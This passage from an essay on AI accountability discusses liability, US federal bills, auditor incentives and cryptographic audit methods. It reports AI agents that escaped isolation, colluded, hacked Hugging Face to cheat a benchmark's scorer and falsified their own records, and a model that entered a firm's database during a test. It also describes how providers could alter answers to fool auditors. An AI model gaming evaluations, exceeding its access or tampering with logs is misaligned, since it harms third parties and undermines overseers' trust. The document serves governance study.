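The harsh penalty makes the lender too cautious. After an encouraging signal, the risky rule now has an expected profit of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−6) = 2, compared with 3 for the conservative rule, so the lender refuses loans that the regulator would have liked it to make.

Inspecting every model before deployment beats the first three regimes if the cost of an inspection, c, is below 0.75. Inspecting only after a bad outcome reduces the expected cost to c/4, because a lender that fears inspection uses the risky rule in bad times only when an encouraging signal turns out to be wrong, which happens in a quarter of cases. Every lender inspected will then have followed the rules. But inspections deter misconduct only while lenders expect them, so a regulator that skipped them to save money would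 lose the benefit.

This example favors inspections more than it first appears to. Gillis and colleagues also consider a lighter penalty that cuts the lender's profit to zero after a bad outcome. The lender then uses the risky rule after an encouraging signal (an expected profit of 4 against 3) and the conservative rule after a discouraging one (1 against 0). The regulator gets its full 2.75 without inspecting anything. Any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 has the same effect. The lender's expected profit is 3.25, compared with 3.75 under inspection, because it is sometimes penalized for bad luck. So the case for inspection depends on whether the regulator can set the right penalty, and on how much it minds punishing lenders that did nothing wrong.

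Gillis and colleagues warn that penalties may also fail when a firm has little to lose. Suppose the economy still has a 40% chance of doing well after a discouraging signal. The regulator continues to prefer the conservative rule, by 2 to 1.4. But if the lender can go bankrupt, its profit never falls below zero. The risky rule then earns it 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 even under the heaviest possible penalty, while the conservative rule earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, so the lender will choose the risky rule whatever the fine. In such cases, Gillis and colleagues would have the regulator check the model before deployment.

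The regulator may not understand a complex model well enough to do that, and may have to rely on a simplified description. Gillis and colleagues add a third lending rule to the example, an imprecise one that neither side wants. A description that identifies the risky rule is enough for the regulator, but one that only separates the imprecise rule from the other two is useless, because the regulator still cannot tell the risky rule from the conservative one. An auditor therefore doesn't need a full explanation of a model, but does need to understand the points on which the firm's interests differ from the public's.

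### What a regulator loses by waiting

In a simpler example with invented numbers, half of all lenders are careful and half are reckless. Bad outcomes occur in 20% of careful lenders' cases and 50% of reckless lenders' cases, or 35% overall (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50%). Careful lenders account for 10 of those 35 percentage points, so if the regulator fined every lender that had a bad outcome, two in seven fines would go to careful lenders.

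Suppose the regulator instead inspects a lender's model only after a bad outcome, and fines the lender only if it was reckless. The regulator then makes 35 inspections for every 100 lenders. But half of the reckless lenders never have a bad outcome, so the regulator never inspects them.

A larger fine can make up for the chance that recklessness goes unpunished. If recklessness earns a lender an extra $1 million and carries a 50% chance of a fine, the fine has to exceed $2 million to deter it. If the bad outcome followed only once in a thousand cases, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. Fining companies only after harm occurs is therefore a weak way to control rare disasters, unless the companies that might cause them are rich enough to pay such fines.

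### Who has to prove what

Liability also relies on checks after harm, but the victim usually brings the case. Under strict liability, the victim must prove that the company's product or activity caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Gillis and colleagues observe that this outcome rule effectively makes the company an insurer. In a negligence case, the victim must also prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is a rule about the company's conduct, which a court applies after the harm.

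Liability is an accountability mechanism in which a court acts as Bovens's forum. It may not need routine audits, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has its own reason to test its products, and officials do not have to inspect the many companies that harm nobody.

A court needs evidence to decide who is liable. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a customer's savings to a stranger. Her bank statement proves the loss, but not whether the bank or the model's developer was at fault. Her lawyers would want to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and permissions the bank had given it, what actions it took, and whether the developer's tests had turned up similar mistakes. Only the two companies would have these records, and a court can't make them hand over logs they never kept. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to keep logs, and an inspector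 can easily check whether the logs exist.

The victim also has to notice the harm. The bank's customer will notice that her savings have gone, but the rejected job applicant has no similar sign that she was harmed, so liability alone protects her much less.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

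A separate EU directive on defective products remains in place, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers software, does not require victims to prove carelessness, and makes some facts easier to establish. But it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

### Liability instead of risk categories

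Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would make liability the main way of regulating AI. They criticise the draft AI Act for extending the logic of product safety to AI. In product safety, lawmakers start with a possible harm and work backwards to precautions that might prevent it. This is manageable for a toaster, but an AI system can do so many things that the list of harms and categories keeps growing. When ChatGPT became popular, for example, the EU's member states and the European Parliament each proposed a new category for general-purpose technology.

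Kretschmer and colleagues considered two of the draft's duties especially unrealistic. The first required training data to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. A developer can recognise an error only if it already has a good idea of the truth, and the truth changes, so a model trained on data that was accurate last year may produce wrong outputs today. Paywalls and privacy laws also put some important data out of reach. The second duty was human oversight. People cannot review every output of a busy system, rare mistakes may not appear in a sample, and a person may react too slowly to prevent the damage.

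Kretschmer and colleagues want the law to focus on a system's inputs. If a system broke the law, the company would have to know what data went into it and how to retrain it to fix the problem. They would divide liability between developers and deployers according to how often the system is deployed and where the problem came from. Data can become unreliable because somebody manipulates it, as when websites try to influence a model's answers, or because the world changes.

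Their objection to the data rule is weaker against the final Act, which requires data to be complete and error-free only as far as possible. Their own proposal also depends on good records, because a company cannot say what data it used unless it kept track at the time. A company that doubts anyone will sue has little reason to keep those records, so a documentation duty like the one in the Act would help make liability work.

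The suits against OpenAI will test how well existing law works for chatbots. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

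A family that sues over a suicide has to connect the death to particular conversations, which is hard if the person was already ill. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public can often avoid that problem by comparing what the company said about safety with what its staff knew. The state would still need internal test results, complaints and chat logs, but it can use the court's powers to get them. These cases could produce a thorough examination of a developer's conduct without an auditing law, though only after people have allegedly come to harm.

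### Harm that a company cannot pay for

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works badly if companies cannot pay for all the harm they might cause or if victims are unlikely to sue. He argued that safety regulation works badly if officials know less about the risks than the companies do. Frontier AI has all of these problems, so neither approach looks sufficient on its own.

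Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as the deaths that would follow if a model helped somebody start a pandemic. Defenders of liability can reply that its main purpose is to change how companies behave beforehand, but the threat of liability only does this if it is large enough.

Consider a developer worth $10 billion whose model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent ten times that amount in expected damage.

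Mandatory insurance could narrow this gap. If the law required the developer to carry $50 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out $50 million a year and would have to charge at least that much. If the insurer waived this charge for a developer that took the precaution, the precaution would be worth buying. But if the precaution cost $400 million, the developer would still have no financial reason to buy it, even though the benefit to the public would exceed the cost.

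Insurance brings back routine checks, because an insurer that wants to set a fair price has to find out how safe the developer is. But insurers normally estimate risk from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They might refuse to cover the worst risks, or charge every developer the same premium, which would not reward safety.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to deal with uninsurable risks. When a model causes modest harm but could easily have caused a disaster, a court would add damages for the disaster that did not happen. The developer would then pay something before a real disaster could leave it unable to pay. A court might treat the hacking incidents of 2026 this way, since the models' reckless actions did limited damage. Judges would have to estimate how likely a much worse result had been, and experts would probably disagree widely.

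Causation remains hard to prove in other cases. A criminal may have used several models and a textbook, and a developer that published its model's weights may have no record of what people did with them. Strict liability does not help, because the victim still has to prove who caused the harm. A legal presumption of causation, like the one in the abandoned EU directive, would help, but it would sometimes make the wrong company pay.

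Liability is still needed despite these weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed American framework, calls liability for severe harm the backstop that would give the framework's other duties consequences. It adds that the framework mentions liability only as a principle, so lawmakers would still have to write a workable standard.

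### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who examines a model and when.

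| Bill | Who examines models | Role before release | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The least prescriptive of the three |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Tests before internal use as well as public release, against government standards | Liability for developers, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

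The FRONTIER Act relies most on disclosure. Its original version, from July, required a developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than its deployment, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The developer then had to report critical safety incidents, and large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from models they used internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on that version, explains that the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects, but the revised bill would not block stronger state laws.

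In Gillis and colleagues' terms, a report is a limited check before deployment, and incident reporting is a check on outcomes. A system that relies on these checks can respond to a danger the developer notices and admits, but it is less useful against one the developer has missed.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would put the main check before release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the administration later cleared a broad launch. A statutory licence would at least give developers a stated procedure instead of private requests.

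The SAFE AI Act would also require checks before a company uses a model internally, so it would cover unreleased models like those in the incidents that Bodkin and colleagues mention. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for independent examinations of models before internal and external deployment.

The bill also comes close to regulating inputs. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what they put into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. Gillis and colleagues find that limits set before training make most sense when inspecting the trained model is very costly, or when the firm's aims differ sharply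 from the public's. People who fear losing control of self-improving AI usually believe at least one of these conditions holds.

After deployment, the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, the security firm whose database Claude Mythos 5 entered during a test might have had a claim against Anthropic. The test logs, which recorded the model's actions, would have given the firm good evidence. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the government could also impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

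The SAFE AI Act therefore covers the most stages, but testing before release catches only the faults that the tests can detect. A government evaluator using tests like Anthropic's might have approved Mythos 5. Liability for harm after release gives a developer a reason to keep looking for faults that the tests missed.

A release check also needs enough people to carry it out. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI is an obvious choice to decide which models are safe to release, because the roles would be clear and it already evaluates models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement could be enforced only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. It also suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. If each of the five submitted one new or substantially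 changed model a month, and a team needed six weeks to test each one, the 60 models a year would require 360 weeks of work, or about seven full-time teams. With only three teams, the government would have to delay releases or approve models without testing them properly.

Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after signing. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until the government's evaluators were in place, the Secretary might have to learn about a dangerous model from its developer or from someone it had already harmed.

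## Who the auditors are and whether their evidence can be trusted

Each of the three federal bills would have outsiders examine a developer's models. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. It also supplies the evidence, such as a model's answers, a list of training data, an employer's hiring records or the minutes of a board meeting. A company can alter any of this evidence to pass an audit, and even without meaning to deceive, it may hand over whatever was easiest to find.

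### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. In 1996 its High Court decided that government inspections had failed to control pollution, and ordered the dirtiest plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor had to visit three times and measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water. The rules looked strict, because an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

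But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit. Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around two cities to reformed audits for two years.

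| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements (back-checks) | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
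| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

For the back-checks, staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot as the auditor, typically ten days later. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked a sample of the other plants without telling the auditors. Ordinary auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, where the regulator was unlikely to look closely.

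Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed audits, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most harshly, made the largest cuts.

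The experiment cannot show which part of the reform produced the results, because the plants received every part at once. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforced each other. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

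Central payment would be easy to copy in AI. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could pay the auditors from it. Random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, where the experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model. If three auditors served six developers, a random draw would still stop a developer from dismissing a critical auditor. But every auditor would expect to deal with every developer again soon, perhaps as a customer for its other services. Three auditors would also be too few to sort into the accuracy bands that decided fees in Gujarat.

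Back-checks might work better in AI for some findings. The smoke from a chimney changes daily, but a second auditor can rerun a test on a stored copy of the same model. Suppose an audit contains 40 repeatable findings, and a second auditor repeats eight at random. If the first auditor had falsified ten of the 40, the second would have only about an 8% chance of picking none of the false ones. This would not help with a judgement such as whether a board is independent, on which two honest auditors may disagree. The polluters in Gujarat also had reason to fear an accurate report, since the regulator often punished plants when it had evidence against them, but AI developers will have less reason to fear one if nobody has the power to act on it.

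### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chose who would investigate, much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. The company had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which many tasks were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored so they could cheat.

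Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe both what they found and the terms they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and agreed to answer seven questions:

- which models took part;
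- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the benchmark itself contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question, and the others resembled ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier article. The agreement let the investigators explain how the agents behaved, but it excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, and whether the company had investigated and fixed the problem properly. It also excluded anything after 13 July, although the agents kept intruding into OpenAI's own systems after that date. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

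OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It was 37 pages long and the investigators' report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment informed its analysis. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication and had not agreed to check it, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's claims.

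OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of their terms. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They stated that it had not, and marked one place where OpenAI had cut details of how the main model was trained and used. This is a sensible safeguard for any audit involving trade secrets, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

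The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for their analysis. Working without a fee removes one conflict of interest, but an organisation that wants to investigate the next incident still needs the developer to give it access.

The investigators' evidence improved a great deal over the six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. If the investigators had stopped there, they would have published conclusions based on about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They had the same records on the second visit. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, covering the agents that a simple search linked to the main message board. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit.

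The investigators also checked the records against a separate file of the agents' messages. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. An auditor can use this check whenever a company supplies two sets of records that should agree. But the investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, an internal research prototype. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

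About 7% of the records used as evidence contained false entries that the agents themselves had made while experimenting with ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. The investigators noticed only small, obvious falsifications, but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Many records also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them and report back. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could verify only some of it. The investigators found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Future investigators could reduce this risk by using a different company's model, if the developer allowed it to read the records.

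Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise an excellent precedent, and it probably is one for access to raw evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for California's AI safety laws, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. His criticism is about the agreed scope. The exercise was also not an audit in the strict sense, because nobody had set a standard for OpenAI to meet.

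No law required OpenAI to give the investigators access, or even to report the breach to California. A state emergency official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face started during an evaluation, and nobody was physically hurt.

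Legislators had defined incidents narrowly, limiting some categories to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that developers would have to report hacking only if it led to physical harm, whereas New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed it but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

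### Protecting the evidence

Some technical methods let an auditor rely less on the developer's word. One uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents stay encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read them. The developer and the auditor first agree on a program that will run the tests, release only the scores and delete everything else. The chip then issues a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. After both sides check the statement, the developer sends in its encrypted model weights and the auditor sends in its encrypted test questions.

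The auditor therefore cannot copy the model, and the developer cannot see the questions or change the scores. This would answer a developer's main objection to white-box audits, and it slows the model only slightly. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chips with models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that the protection slowed most queries by less than 7%.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Security researchers have also broken enclaves on machines they could physically handle, and developers often control the machines that run their models, so a neutral data centre would be safer. The auditor must still confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, for example by comparing its digital fingerprint with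 one from the public service.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it, relying on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The auditor then submits a question, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check this proof without seeing the weights. A developer that used another model or made up the answer could not realistically produce a valid proof.

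*NanoZK* (2026) applies this to companies that sell access to language models. A company may secretly serve a cheaper model to a customer who pays for a large one, and at present only contracts discourage this. The method builds the proof layer by layer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to an audit. The developer commits to a saved version of its model before the auditor chooses an evaluation, so it cannot pick a model to suit the test. The developer then proves the result.

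Producing these proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a 400-billion-parameter model would need nearly eight hours. A thousand such proofs would take about 7,700 chip-hours, or $15,000 at $2 an hour. An auditor could afford that for a thousand short answers, but the method would be unworkable for the OpenAI agents' records, many of which were millions of tokens long.

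A proof also shows only which model produced an answer. The committed model may be dangerous in ways the auditor's questions did not reveal, and customers may still receive a different model unless they get proofs too.

Godinot and colleagues proposed a much lighter method in August 2026, in which the provider does not know which questions count. Applied to the hiring tool, it would have these steps:

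1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a large set of test CVs.
2. The vendor runs the tool on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the CVs at random and retrieves only those answers, using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. The vendor cannot tell which ones the auditor took, and the auditor learns nothing about the rest.
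4. The auditor compares the selection rates of different groups.

The auditor also includes a few control questions whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps from using the tool as an ordinary customer. If the vendor has altered one of those answers, the auditor catches it. The chance of this is

P = 1 − (1 − q × a)^k

where a is the share of answers the vendor altered, k is the number of control questions and q is the chance that the vendor fails to recognise a control question.

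In one test, Godinot and colleagues used the records of American criminal defendants. Their model's predictions for two racial groups differed by 16.4 percentage points, and they calculated how many answers a dishonest provider would have to alter to hide half of that gap. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, altering 39 (2.8%) would be enough. Under the new method, the provider would have to alter 156 of 2,778 (5.6%) to be reasonably sure of passing. With q at 0.8, the chance of catching the provider rises from 68% to 90% with 50 control questions, and from 20% to 37% with ten.

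The method is weak when one group is small. In a test on social media posts, the smallest group made up 8% of the data, and even 50 control questions gave less than a 3% chance of detection. The provider also knows every test case, so it could still change its answers across the whole set.

Each retrieval takes between 0.001 and 3.6 seconds, depending on how many answers the provider has stored. Even at the slowest, 1,389 retrievals would take less than an hour and a half. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals, which Goyal and colleagues found so useful for detecting altered responses. But the experiments used small classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, and nobody has yet shown that the method works well for language models, which write free text.

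A regulator could reasonably require enclaves now for tests of large models, and hidden questions for tests of hiring and lending tools. Proofs suit short, high-stakes checks. None of these methods would have repaired the records of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents tampered with them as they were being written. Preventing such tampering requires a logging system that the agents cannot access.

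### Inspectors and overseers

Technical methods protect evidence but cannot make an auditor ask awkward questions. Whether an auditor asks them depends more on who employs it and what happens to it if it is too lenient.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What can happen to a lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | The government | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Managers or legislators may step in |
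| Private auditors with an oversight body | The developer | The developer | The body can fine or ban it |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | The developer | It can lose its licence, and its clients their legal protection |
| Audits on the Gujarat model | A public body, at random | A central fund | Back-checks expose it and reduce its fee |

Government inspectors, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, do not depend on developers for fees, and a law can give them the power to demand evidence. But Gujarat turned to private auditors because its inspections had failed. An AI agency would have to hire people developers can pay much more, and its inspectors might hope to work for those developers later. A government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race may also prefer not to find problems.

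Inspectors also have to know what exists before they can examine it. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that outsiders mostly know what companies have chosen to tell them. She would require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. The government could then quickly halt a dangerous model's use by suspending its registration. The registry's staff would also gain expertise that a later inspectorate could use.

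An oversight body leaves auditing to private firms but supervises them. The United States created one for the auditors of public companies in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. This body decides who may audit, investigates poor work and imposes fines. Duflo and colleagues observe that its creation did not fundamentally change the auditors' incentives, because companies still choose and pay them. Three former heads of the American securities regulator had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but legislators did not adopt the idea.

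For AI, such a body could start by requiring accreditation, in which a recognised authority confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial. Desai, whose own firm sells accredited assurance, wants auditors to disclose their business ties to a developer and submit to independent quality reviews. Her example of a conflict of interest is a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. A rule against auditing one's own work would be easy to enforce.

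Some developers prefer evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors who are more independent but have less access. An oversight body could make embedded evaluators more trustworthy by having outsiders repeat some of their tests.

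### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark went further in 2023, proposing "regulatory markets". The government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which should encourage them to invent better ways of checking compliance. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

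*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards and audit developers every year. A developer that joined and met the standards could not be sued in tort (the law of civil wrongs) when a customer misused its model to harm someone. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would play a similar role to these private bodies.

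The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could not have relied on it after the Hugging Face breach. It would apply if a criminal used a certified chatbot to defraud a pensioner. She could sue the criminal, if he could be found, but not the developer.

Ball defends this by comparing AI to the telephone network. Fraudsters use telephones, but their victims cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks no firm could pay for every misuse of a technology with so many purposes. But a telephone company has little influence over what callers say, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests. Protection from lawsuits weakens the developer's financial reason to do so, and the verifier's standards would have to compensate for that. Ball accepts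 that lawmakers could withhold full protection above a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

Verifiers may compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Ball would have the commission review each verifier periodically and revoke its licence if it had been negligent. All the verifier's clients would then lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a verifier known for low standards.

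This deters leniency only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and the legal protection is worth $500 million. If the verifier has a 2% chance of losing its licence in a given year, the developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it will still choose the lenient verifier. It would choose a stricter one only if that chance exceeded 4%.

The commission might also hesitate to punish a verifier that served several leading developers. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when the accounting firm KPMG admitted to tax fraud. They settled rather than go to trial, partly because a conviction might have destroyed one of only four large accounting firms. If AI had three verifiers, revoking one licence could leave a third of the industry without a verifier, and those companies would lobby hard against it. If the commission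 could also impose fines, it would have a penalty it could more easily threaten and carry out.

Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Many of the experts a verifier needs will have worked for frontier developers and may still own shares in them. Ball acknowledges the problem and suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff from industry. These rules are reasonable, but each shrinks an already small pool of qualified people.

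Verifiers can compete only if developers are free to choose between them, but in Gujarat that freedom was part of what made auditors lenient. A partial solution would be to let each developer choose its verifier but have the commission randomly assign a different one to repeat a fifth of the tests, with payment from a central fund. Verifiers could still compete on price and method, but each would know that a rival might check its work. With only two or three verifiers, the commission would also have to watch for them colluding to overlook each other's mistakes, and it might need a few government inspectors to repeat some tests.
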